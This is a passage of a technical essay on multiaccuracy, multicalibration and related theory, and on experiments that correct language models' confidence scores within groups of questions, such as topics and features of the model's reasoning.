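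They then prove that distribution-free calibration is possible only if the confidences take at most countably many values, rather than a continuous range. This rules out two popular methods, Platt scaling and temperature scaling, which pass a model's confidences through a smooth increasing curve. The curve keeps different confidences different, so no two examples may share one, and calibration is then as hard as estimating $\eta(x)$. Even with unlimited data, these methods can't guarantee that, 90% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy will stay within a margin smaller than 20 percentage points.

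*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the trouble a continuous range causes. Suppose a model gets 75% of its answers right and always states 75%, so its ECE is zero. If it instead states 74.99% whenever it is right and 75.01% whenever it is wrong, its stated confidence barely changes, but accuracy is now 100% at the first value and 0% at the second, and the ECE jumps to about 0.375. The paper proposes *cutoff calibration error*, which measures calibration over intervals of confidence instead of at single values. A trainer can estimate it reliably from data, and a low value guarantees that users who act whenever confidence is above some threshold would gain little by moving that threshold.

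Sorting answers into a fixed number of groups avoids the impossibility. With ten groups of 1,000 graded answers each, the bound from Gupta and colleagues guarantees with 90% probability that every group's observed accuracy is within about 7 percentage points of its true accuracy. With 100 answers per group, the margin is 34 points, much wider than the standard error of 5 points because it must hold for all ten groups at once and under any distribution. The bound requires only each group's size and score, so a trainer who has only totals can still use it.

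A language model that states whole percentages has only 101 possible confidences, so the impossibility doesn't apply to it. But guaranteeing a margin of 5 points for all 101 would take about 250,000 graded answers if the answers were spread evenly and accuracy was near 50%, compared with about 18,000 for ten possible confidences.

### What repeated answers and assumptions add

These theorems limit what a trainer can prove, not how good the confidences are. Even if a model stated the exact item probability for every question, one grade per question would never be enough to certify it. So the theorems are no reason to prefer a shared target to a more specific one. A trainer can certify the shared target as a group accuracy, but needs something beyond one grade per question to certify the specific one.

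Repeated sampling can provide a statistical guarantee about a single example. The impossibility results assume that the trainer rarely or never sees the same example twice, but a trainer can often sample a model's answers to the same question as many times as needed. If the model is right in 7 of 10 independent attempts, a standard 95% interval for $\eta(x)$ runs from 35% to 93%. With 70 of 100, it runs from 60% to 79%. These intervals require no assumptions about other questions, but they hold only for the same prompt and settings.

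Repeated questions can help even when they occur by chance. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, found that intervals for item probabilities can become narrow as data grow if and only if the number of distinct examples that commonly occur is smaller than the square of the sample size. For 1,000 graded answers, the limit is on the order of a million questions. At roughly that number, a sample of 1,000 also stops containing repeats, which are the only direct evidence of whether a model's success on a question varies.

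A trainer can also make assumptions about how questions relate to each other. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if outcomes depend linearly on the features, with normally distributed noise of constant variance, the textbook prediction interval has exact conditional coverage for every $x$. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) assumes only local regularity and bounds the conditional coverage of prediction sets based on nearest neighbours. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) bounds the average error in conditional coverage by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of the sample size. The second, which more data can't reduce, depends on how well the trainer's model of the thresholds can fit the true ones.

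For confidence targets, the natural assumption is that a model has similar accuracy on similar questions. If so, we can learn a lot about $\eta(x)$ from the grades of neighbouring questions. But the assumption may fail, for example for "10 × 10" and "47 × 83". A guarantee that relies on it can then be false, and one grade per question may not be enough to detect this.

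## Can one confidence be right for many overlapping groups?

A trainer can set the confidences for all questions together, so that they fit every group's accuracy at once. The trainer then doesn't have to choose between the total for astronomy questions and the total for numerical questions when setting a confidence for "How many moons does Neptune have?". Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed this idea to protect against discrimination. They imagine a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability may be right on average for the community, but it hurts the members who are likely to repay, even if the lender could have identified them from its records.

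### Two standards

*Multiaccuracy* requires the mean confidence to match the accuracy in every group on a list. The groups may overlap. If $c(x)$ is the confidence on question $x$ and $\alpha$ is the largest gap the trainer will accept, the condition is

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[c(x) - Y \mid x \in G]\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every listed group } G.$$

*Multicalibration* requires calibration inside every listed group:

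$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x \in G,\ c(x) = v] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every listed group } G \text{ and every confidence } v.$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow exceptions for a small fraction of each group, because some confidence levels will have too few members to check.

Multiaccuracy alone is a weak requirement. Suppose every answer in a group has a 50% chance of being right, and a model states 100% confidence in half of them and 0% in the rest. The mean confidence is correct, but each confidence is off by 50 points. Multicalibration rules this out, because the answers given 100% confidence are right only half the time.

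*Calibrated multiaccuracy* lies between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. It requires multiaccuracy and also calibration over all questions together. The following model meets this standard but is not multicalibrated. Each combination of topic and confidence has the same number of answers.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy on maths | Accuracy on history | Accuracy on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
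| 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |

Mean confidence and accuracy are both 55% for each topic, and the last column shows perfect calibration overall. But the model is underconfident in its better maths answers and overconfident in its better history answers.

### What four totals leave open

Suppose a test has equal numbers of short and long questions on maths and history, and the trainer receives four accuracy figures: 60% for maths, 80% for history, 85% for short questions and 55% for long ones. The trainer could combine them by starting from the overall accuracy of 70% and adjusting for each property, adding 10 points for history or subtracting 10 for maths, then adding 15 for short questions or subtracting 15 for long ones.

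| Questions | True accuracy | Additive fit | Error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short maths | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| Long maths | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| Short history | 90% | 95% | +5 points |
| Long history | 70% | 65% | −5 points |

The additive fit matches all four totals exactly, so it is multiaccurate, but it misses every cell of the table by 5 points. The errors cancel within each group. The totals alone are not enough to detect them, because accuracy on short maths questions could be anywhere from 70% to 100% without changing the totals, as long as the other cells changed to compensate.

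The additive fit is still much better than a single confidence for everything. Its mean squared error against the true cell accuracies is 0.0025, compared with 0.035 for stating 70% on all questions. But this depends on topic and length having nearly separate effects. Suppose the model gets every short maths and long history question right, and every long maths and short history question wrong. Accuracy is then 50% for each topic and each length, so the additive fit is 50% everywhere and misses every cell by 50 points.

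A trainer with individual grades can find the 5-point errors by checking, for example, the maths answers given with 75% confidence, of which 80% are right. In this example, the trainer could also find the errors by sorting all the answers by confidence alone, because each cell has a different confidence. In the earlier example with confidences of 70% and 40%, the trainer would have to sort by topic as well. If confidence can depend only on topic and length, the four true accuracies are the only confidences here that are exactly multicalibrated on maths, history, short and long questions.

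Even multicalibration misses the more extreme pattern above, where accuracy is 100% in two cells and 0% in the other two. Stating 50% everywhere is then perfectly calibrated within each group (maths, history, short and long questions). To find the problem, the trainer would have to add a combination such as "short maths" to the list of groups.

The guarantee a trainer can get therefore depends on the data:

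- With totals only, the trainer can enforce multiaccuracy, and only on the groups that the evaluator reports. Even this requires the model's mean confidence on each group, which the evaluator must supply if the questions are private.
- With one grade per answer, the trainer can enforce multicalibration on any list of groups that are large enough to measure. An evaluator could also make this possible without releasing the questions, by reporting accuracy for each confidence band within each group.
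- With many samples per question, the trainer can treat each question as a group of its own and estimate its item probability directly.

### Correcting the confidences one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave a simple algorithm for multiaccuracy, which they credit to earlier work:

1. Start with a confidence of 50% for every question.
2. Find a listed group whose accuracy differs from its mean confidence by more than the accepted gap.
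3. Add the difference to the confidence of every question in that group, cutting off any result below 0% or above 100%.
4. Repeat until no listed group has too large a gap.

For multicalibration, the trainer looks for a gap between confidence and accuracy at one confidence level within a group, such as maths answers with 70% to 80% confidence, and shifts only those confidences. The final confidences can serve as training targets.

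With the four totals above, the first shifts raise mean confidence to 60% for maths and 80% for history. Short questions then have a mean confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 85%, so the algorithm raises their confidence by 15 points. This moves the mean confidence for maths off target again, to 67.5%. Lowering confidence on the long questions by 15 points brings it back to 60%, and the algorithm stops at the additive fit.

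One might worry that in harder cases the corrections would keep undoing each other forever. They can't, because each one lowers the Brier score. Let $\Delta$ be the accuracy of the selected answers minus their mean confidence, and let $\mu$ be their share of all answers. Adding $\Delta$ to one answer's confidence lowers its squared error by

$$(c-Y)^2 - (c+\Delta-Y)^2 = 2\Delta(Y-c) - \Delta^2.$$

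The average of $Y-c$ over the selected answers is $\Delta$, so the average reduction among them is $2\Delta^2 - \Delta^2 = \Delta^2$. As Roth and colleagues show, the Brier score over all answers therefore falls by exactly $\mu\Delta^2$. Clipping the confidences to $[0,1]$ may lower the score further but can't raise it.

In the example, the Brier score starts at 0.25. The four shifts lower it by 0.005, 0.045, 0.01125 and 0.01125, bringing it to 0.1775. If the trainer has grades and continues to multicalibration, correcting each of the four cells by 5 points lowers the score to 0.175, the lowest possible for confidences that depend only on topic and length.

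This also limits the number of shifts. If each gap is larger than $\alpha$ and each group contains at least a share $\gamma$ of the questions, every shift lowers the Brier score by more than $\alpha^2\gamma$. The score starts at 0.25 and can't go below zero, so there can be at most $0.25/(\alpha^2\gamma)$ shifts. For gaps of 5 points and groups with at least 5% of the questions, the limit is 2,000. The limit is higher for multicalibration, because the questions at one confidence level within a group can be a much smaller set.

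In practice the trainer has only an estimate $\hat\Delta$ of the gap. Shifting the confidence by $\hat\Delta$ lowers the Brier score by $\mu\bigl(\Delta^2 - (\hat\Delta-\Delta)^2\bigr)$, so the shift still helps as long as the error in the estimate is smaller than the gap.

The trainer can also start from a model's existing confidences instead of 50%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration then reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, and that if it changes the predictions a lot, the new ones are better. So the trainer can fit many groups at once and still distinguish between their members. A shared target for each group would erase differences already reflected in the model's confidences, while multicalibration preserves any that fit the grades.

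### How many grades are needed?

Reusing the same grades for every shift creates a risk of overfitting, because the trainer chooses which answers to examine next based on what the earlier grades showed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues dealt with this using techniques from differential privacy, which limit the influence of any single record. Their algorithm needs a number of grades proportional to

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}}.$$

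The number of grades needed depends far more on the accepted gap than on the length of the list. Halving the gap multiplies the number of grades by about 45, while going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm of the number of groups.

Researchers have since shown that far fewer grades are enough. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number needed grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted error. The proof that this many are enough uses an algorithm from 2025. Ordinary calibration needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because a model can achieve it by always stating its overall accuracy. The $\varepsilon^{-3}$ requirement applies when the list of groups gets longer as the accepted error shrinks. A short, fixed list of $k$ groups divides the questions into at most $2^k$ cells, and a trainer can measure the accuracy in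 each. Maths, history, short and long questions form only four cells, and 400 grades in each would give standard errors of at most 2.5 percentage points.

The algorithm from 2025 produces a randomised predictor, which can give the same question different confidences on different occasions. Randomness can make calibration look better than it should. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common cases, one where the outcome is always 0 and one where it is always 1. In the first case, a predictor states 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and in the second it does the reverse. It is perfectly calibrated, although it never states a confidence close to the truth. If its random choices are fixed in advance, so that each case always gets the same number, the calibration error is at least 1/6. The paper nevertheless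 gives a way to reach the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate with fixed predictions. The effect of randomness is relevant to language models because they may state a different confidence each time they answer the same question.

In November, *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) settled the rate for the intermediate standard. The table compares the rates for a list of 1,000 groups. It leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors, so the numbers are useful only for comparing rows.

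| Guarantee | Main terms ($L$ = log of the number of groups) | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | $L/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,800 | 69,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised | $L/\varepsilon^2 + 1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ | 4,600 | 169,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed | $L/\varepsilon^2 + L^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ | 8,400 | 480,000 |
| Multicalibration | $L/\varepsilon^2 + 1/\varepsilon^3$ | 10,800 | 1,070,000 |

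These bounds guarantee less for small groups, because the error $\varepsilon$ weights each gap by the group's share of all questions. In a group with 5% of the questions, a gap of 20 points contributes only 0.01, and an accepted error of 0.05 puts no limit on the gap. Keeping the average gap in such a group to 5 points requires $\varepsilon = 0.0025$, and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is then 64 million. This is a worst-case rate, and many real problems are probably much easier, but a long list of small groups is still unrealistic for a trainer with a few thousand grades.

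A list of groups can also be too long to search, such as a list of every group that a small decision tree could define. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies algorithms that call a subroutine to find the group most closely related to the current errors, instead of searching the list. They need roughly $d/\varepsilon^3$ grades, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the groups, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3 + d/\varepsilon^2$ for an algorithm that can search everything. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 800,000 grades instead of 48,000, again ignoring constants. Okoroafor also proves that for some collections of groups, measuring how far a given model is from multicalibration is computationally harder than training a multicalibrated one, so an outside auditor may have a harder job than the developer.

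### Using disagreement to find a bad group

Requiring confidences to be right for every group on a list rarely determines each confidence, so two trainers can meet the same requirement with very different numbers. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes three validated risk scores for heart disease. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

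Roth and Tolbert call this the reference class problem *at scale*, which they think statistics can solve, unlike the problem for a single individual. Their solution is Reconcile, a procedure from the earlier paper by Roth and colleagues, which turns the disagreement itself into a new reference class:

1. Find all questions on which the two models' confidences differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If these are less than a share $\alpha$ of all questions, stop.
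2. Divide them into those where the first model is more confident and those where the second is.
3. Measure the accuracy in both sets, and find the set and model with the largest error, weighting the squared gap by the size of the set.
4. Shift that model's confidences on that set by the gap, then start again.

At least one of the two sets contains half of the disagreements or more. The models' mean confidences there differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so whatever the true accuracy is, at least one model must be off by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. Correcting the largest error lowers that model's Brier score by at least $(\alpha/2)(\varepsilon/2)^2 = \alpha\varepsilon^2/8$, or at least half as much if the procedure rounds its corrections, as the published version does. Since a Brier score can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop, and they stop only when the models agree.

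Suppose one trainer sets confidences by topic alone and another by length alone, and they want to agree to within 10 points on the four kinds of question from before. Here is what Reconcile does:

| Questions | True accuracy | By topic | By length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short maths | 80% | 60%, corrected to 80% | 85% |
| Long maths | 40% | 60% | 55% |
| Short history | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Long history | 70% | 80% | 55%, corrected to 70% |

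The trainers disagree substantially about short maths and long history. Reconcile first fixes the larger error, the topic-based confidence for short maths, and then the length-based confidence for long history. After these two corrections, the two sets of confidences are within 10 points of each other everywhere. But on long maths questions they are 60% and 55%, while the true accuracy is 40%. Both are too high, so comparing them didn't reveal the error.

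Roth and Tolbert give a sense of how many rounds and graded examples a larger problem needs. Suppose both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1, and the goal is for them to agree to within 0.05 on 95% of examples, with 95% certainty that the procedure succeeds. If we ignore constants, this takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 graded examples. With constants included, the explicit bound that Roth and colleagues prove allows up to 25,600 rounds at these settings. The figure of 34,000 examples also assumes that the trainer uses special techniques to reuse data between rounds. With fresh data for every round, the same rough calculation gives about 960,000 examples. None of these numbers depends on how complicated the models are or how much information they have about each question.

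Chang and colleagues go further than Roth and Tolbert and present Reconcile as a solution to the reference class problem itself. They rely on Dawid's proof that valid forecasts converge in the long run, but Dawid's test of validity is far more demanding than Reconcile's, which covers only the cases where two particular models disagree. Roth and Tolbert's more modest claim is the right one, because the long maths questions show that models can pass Reconcile's test and still be far from the accuracy of an easily recognisable group.

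Two reconciled models can also still disagree about individuals. Roth and colleagues imagine a person, Kasey, among the 1% on whom the models differ. They concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but they can promise that such people are rare, so it may be affordable to have experts examine each case. For many questions, a trainer can use repeated sampling instead, which is cheaper. Reconcile would show where repeated sampling is most useful, although it would miss questions on which both models make the same mistake.

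### Does calibration within groups assume the answer?

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) disputes a common argument for calibrating within groups. The argument is that if a risk score is calibrated for each race, a score of 8 out of 10 means the same thing whatever a person's race. Hu replies that people belong to many groups, so this follows only if race is the right reference class for everyone with that score.

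In Hu's example, everyone has a score of 8, and the score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily is a white woman aged 20. The outcome occurs for 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but for 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. Calibration by race and age does not determine which of these numbers applies to Emily. Similarly, if a model is calibrated on maths questions and on short questions, we can't conclude that its stated 80% is the right confidence for a particular short maths question.

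A natural reply is to add the missing groups. If a developer adds men and women to the list, the first correction lowers Emily's probability from 80% to 67.5%. Correcting the predictions for white people at 67.5% lowers it to 65%, and then correcting those for 20-year-olds at 65% raises it to 70%, which is exactly the rate for white women aged 20, although that combination was never on the list. The developer didn't need to know Emily's correct reference class in advance.

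Hu anticipates this kind of reply and argues that multicalibration helps only to the extent that it approaches a solution to the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, since any other is miscalibrated on the group of people it gets wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that calibration on every subgroup can't be achieved, so they require it only for groups that a reasonably simple rule can pick out from the available data. This excludes "the questions this model will get wrong" unless such a rule can predict the errors.

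This restriction makes multicalibration achievable, but a trainer still has to decide which properties to record and which combinations to test. The example with accuracies of 0% and 100% shows how badly a reasonable choice can fail. Hu is therefore right that calibration on some groups doesn't establish what a confidence means for one answer.

The objection has much less force against using multicalibration to set targets. A user who relies on every maths answer with a confidence of 90% wants about 90% of those answers to be right. Calibration within maths guarantees this without any claim about the true probability that a single answer is right. The trainer also doesn't have to defend the list of groups as final. If someone suspects that the model is overconfident about long maths questions, they can propose that group, check it against graded answers, and correct the confidences if the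 suspicion is correct. Roth and colleagues describe a version of this in which a model comes with a fixed data set for testing such challenges, and the number of challenges the set can handle grows exponentially with its size.

### When users ask a different mix of questions

Noarov and Roth define multicalibration as calibration that still holds after reweighting the examples by any function on a list. A group is the special case where the function gives its members a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. This makes multicalibration useful when the mix of questions in use differs from the mix in training.

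The earlier model, which states 70% or 40% confidence on maths and history questions, is perfectly calibrated when half the questions are about maths. If maths rises to 80% of the questions, with the same kinds of maths question as before, its answers with 70% confidence are right 76% of the time, and those with 40% confidence are right 34% of the time. A model calibrated within each topic would stay calibrated, because its accuracy at each confidence level is the same for both topics.

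Multiaccuracy offers weaker protection. The additive fit's mean confidence still matches accuracy if the share of maths questions changes, as long as each topic has equal numbers of short and long questions. But if users ask only short maths questions and long history questions, in equal numbers, the mean confidence is 70% and the accuracy is 75%, even though half the questions are still about maths and half are still short.

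When multicalibration is only approximate, a change in the mix of questions can magnify the remaining error. If some questions become up to ten times as common as in training, and the list covers this reweighting, an error of 0.005 can grow to at most 0.05. A trainer who expects a rare kind of question to become common should therefore add that kind to the list and collect extra grades for it.

The guarantee assumes that accuracy on each question stays the same and that the listed groups capture how the mix of questions changes. If users start asking harder maths questions, a single group for maths is not enough, and the trainer would also need groups that separate those questions by difficulty. The trainer also needs new grades whenever the developer changes the model or its prompt.

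## Does calibrating by group improve language models' confidence in practice?

Calibrating by group improves on plain calibration only if a model is overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four answers, each with a confidence of 80%. The first two have a 60% and a 70% chance of being right, and the last two have a 90% and a 100% chance. The average is 80%, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, but accuracy is 65% for the first two answers and 95% for the last two.

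Correcting both groups by 15 points would lower the expected Brier score by $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. This gives a rough scale for judging experiments. A drop of 0.0025 corresponds to correcting errors of 5 points everywhere, and a drop of 0.04 corresponds to correcting errors of 20 points.

In the main experiments on language models, a separate program corrects the confidence after the model has answered. The program learns the corrections from graded answers and applies them to new answers, while the model stays the same.

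### Clusters and categories

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, introduced multicalibration to this problem. For their main results, they asked a model whether its own answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "True" as the starting confidence. They then formed groups in two ways:

- **Clusters.** An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, which the researchers compress to 20. A clustering algorithm sorts the questions using these numbers and the starting confidence. A criterion similar to the AIC sets the number of clusters.
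- **Self-annotation.** The model answers yes-or-no questions about the prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous or requires high-school knowledge. The experiments used a variant of this. One model drew up a list of 23 overlapping categories, such as algebra and common misconceptions, and the model then picked the likeliest categories for each question. MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, had its own simplified list of topics.

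The standard multicalibration algorithm corrects the answers at one confidence level within one group, which may be only a handful. To reduce overfitting, Detommaso and colleagues made three changes:

1. They correct all answers in a group at or below some confidence level, or all those at or above it. For example, they might correct every maths answer with a confidence of at most 80%, instead of only those at 80%.
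2. These answers have different confidences, so the program fits a curve to them instead of adding the same amount to each.
3. The program stops when the Brier score on separate validation answers no longer falls, or when the next set to correct is too small.

They tested four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six question-answering datasets. The table gives the average Brier scores with clusters as groups. "Plain calibration" is the better of two methods that ignore groups.

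| Dataset | Uncorrected | Plain calibration | Standard multicalibration | Modified multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

Almost all of the improvement came from plain calibration. The modified algorithm lowered the Brier score by at most another 0.0034, which corresponds to errors of about 6 percentage points. The standard algorithm did worse than plain calibration on all six datasets. On MathQA, the models were apparently right only about 22% of the time, and stating 22% for every answer would also score 0.173, so neither kind of calibration usefully separated right answers from wrong ones on that dataset.

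The first change accounted for most of the improvement. On MMLU, it alone lowered the standard algorithm's score from 0.252 to 0.227, while all three changes together lowered it to 0.225. The second change made results worse when used alone.

Detommaso and colleagues also measured calibration within 16 MMLU topics, this time using the self-annotated categories as groups. The modified algorithm had the lowest error on ten of them. Averaged over all 16 topics, the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.091 before correction, 0.027 after the better plain method and 0.023 after the modified algorithm, equivalent to gaps of about 30, 16 and 15 points. So grouping helped, but the researchers' description of it as "substantially" better than plain calibration seems too strong when the comparison is with the better plain method.

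They also tried a method that aims only for multiaccuracy. It used the categories that the models assigned to the questions, and the better plain method didn't, but the two methods' errors differed by at most 0.0004 on any topic. The categories may therefore have carried little information about accuracy.

### A tree over questions and answers

Manggala and colleagues used groups that don't overlap. A small language model, DistilBERT, turns each question and its answer into 768 numbers. A *kd-tree* then splits the question-answer pairs at the median of the first number, splits each half at the median of the second number, and so on. A tree of depth $d$ has up to $2^d$ groups, so depth 0 puts every pair in one group, which is plain calibration. In a tree of depth 7 for OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, one group seemed to be about water, another seemed to be about animals,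 and a third seemed to share only a style of wording.

The tree is built without the grades, and at depth 7 it uses only seven of the 768 numbers. It will separate easy questions from hard ones only if those seven numbers happen to be related to difficulty. In a decision tree fitted to the grades, like the one Chen and colleagues used, the splits are based directly on differences in accuracy.

Within each group, the program sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and replaces the confidence with the accuracy of the bin. If there are $N$ graded answers and each bin has at least $b$ of them, then with probability $1-\alpha$ every new confidence is within

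$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/(b\alpha))}{2(b-1)}}$$

of the true accuracy for its bin. Manggala and colleagues suggest 50 as a possible minimum for $b$. With 5,000 graded answers, that guarantees a margin of only 28 points at 90% certainty. A margin of 10 points takes about 300 answers per bin, which leaves room for at most 16 bins across all groups.

For small groups, Manggala and colleagues also use shrinkage, which they call partial pooling. They fit a hierarchical model in which each group $s$ has its own adjustments $U_s$ and $V_s$ to a shared curve:

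$$\Pr(Y=1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\bigl(B_0 + U_s + (B_1 + V_s)\,h\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the stated confidence. The program then bins the fitted probabilities instead of the raw grades.

The table shows results for Mistral, an open model from 2023, when it states its confidence as a number. The error is the mean gap between confidence and accuracy within the tree's groups.

| Dataset | Plain curve, no groups | Separate bins per group | Bins per group, pooled adjustments | Bins per group, one curve for all |
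|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.149 | 0.160 |
| BigBench | 0.208 | 0.161 | 0.132 | 0.134 |
| TriviaQA | 0.270 | 0.242 | 0.191 | 0.180 |
| SciQ | 0.228 | 0.262 | 0.203 | 0.182 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.282 | 0.288 | 0.232 | 0.225 |

Pooling beat separate bins on every dataset, as we'd expect when groups are small. The method in the last column fits one curve to all the answers and never uses a group's own accuracy. The groups affect only how it bins the stated confidences. It still had the lowest error on three of the five datasets, so differences in accuracy between groups can't explain most of the improvement over the plain curve. Some of the remaining error is probably due to chance, because only a tenth of each dataset was available for testing. For OpenBookQA, that is fewer than 500 answers, spread over many groups and confidence levels.

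Manggala and colleagues give no scores for different depths, but they found that the best depth was never 0. They chose the depth by its effect on *selective answering*, where a system gives an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Their score averages the accuracy of the answers above each threshold, for thresholds from 0 to 1. Compared with the uncorrected confidences, the pooled method raised Mistral's score from 0.255 to 0.306 on MMLU and from 0.451 to 0.474 on SciQ, a set of science questions, but lowered it slightly on TriviaQA, from 0.582 to 0.573.

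The plain curve scored far lower, at 0.126 on MMLU, but this comparison is misleading because thresholds that no answer reaches seem to count as zero, which rewards overconfidence. A model that is right 30% of the time would score 0.27 by always stating 90%, and 0.09 by always stating the correct 30%. The uncorrected confidences benefit from this too. The pooled method roughly matched their score while being much better calibrated, so it probably separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. A fairer test would compare the methods' accuracy when each answers the same share of questions.

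### When ordinary calibration is enough

The grades used to correct a model's confidences could instead be used to train the model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) accounted for this in a much larger comparison, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*. When they tested ordinary training without a correction step, they also trained the model on the grades that multicalibration would have used. According to their slides, they ran 40,000 experiments with ten kinds of model on eight datasets. They found that models that are well calibrated from the start tend to be fairly well calibrated within groups too.

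Their datasets included tables of personal data, images and text. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites their finding that the correction has only a limited effect on tabular data as a reason to also test its method on images and text. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) instead studied predictors that learned from indirect labels and started out poorly calibrated. Correction was especially useful for them because their initial errors were larger.

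The language models in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* had at most 90 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to current ones. Still, the result suggests checking for group errors before calibrating by group. If a model's confidences already match its accuracy on law, medicine and history, correcting each topic separately mostly adds noise. A model that is badly calibrated overall may need only plain calibration, as Detommaso and colleagues' results illustrate.

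### Groups based on how the model reasoned

Two answers on the same topic can have very different chances of being right, and the model's reasoning often contains clues about which is more likely to be correct. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Another language model read each reasoning trace and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently. Each question defines a group, and the groups can overlap.

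In one example, the researchers had already corrected the confidences by topic. Among computer-security answers with a confidence between 70% and 80%, the mean confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the model looked well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50% when the model considered several plausible answers in its trace, and 90.6% among the other 53 answers. The mean confidence was about 76% in both sets, so the model was overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second.

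Fedorova and colleagues compared different groups using the same answers, starting confidences and correction algorithm. These are the Brier scores on new answers:

| Groups used for the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| None (plain calibration) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
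| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Plain calibration again improved the scores most, but grouping helped far more than in the work of Detommaso and colleagues. Using both kinds of group lowered the Brier score by a further 0.025 to 0.046, which corresponds to errors of 16 to 21 points. Reasoning groups did better than topics on three of the four datasets. Adding topics to the reasoning groups made almost no difference except on PopQA, where topics did better. The margin of error on each corrected score is about 0.004, so the small differences between the last two rows on the other datasets mean little.

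It's not clear why topics helped so much more here. On TriviaQA, they lowered the Brier score by 0.024, while Detommaso and colleagues' clusters lowered it by only 0.003. The models and starting confidences differ, and so does the task, because Detommaso and colleagues had each model write four answers to every TriviaQA question and then choose among them.

Correcting by reasoning also improved calibration within topics, although the program had no information about topics. Fedorova and colleagues looked at answers from six MMLU topics where the initial confidence was 90% to 100%. In all six, plain calibration left the confidence too high when the trace expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't. One correction can therefore fix errors in many topics, which takes fewer graded answers than correcting each topic separately. Corrections based on reasoning also worked well on benchmarks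 not used to fit them, though less well than on the original benchmark.

The advantage of reasoning groups makes sense, because groups based only on the question give the same correction to a right answer and a wrong one if they start with the same confidence. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They gave each question a random difficulty, drew ten answers to it, and set the confidence for all ten to the item probability, which is the chance that an answer to that question is right. The confidences had an excellent ECE (0.01) and AUROC (0.83), but contained no information about which of the ten answers were right. Their Brier score was 0.17, compared with 0 for a predictor that gives every right answer a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer a confidence of 0. So even the exact item probability isn't the best possible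 confidence for someone who can also see the answer.

Xia and colleagues found the same weakness in real methods, though they didn't test corrections by group. The method that ranked best on average among the ten they compared predicts success from the model's internal state at the end of the question. The method's confidence hardly changed when the model gave a different answer.

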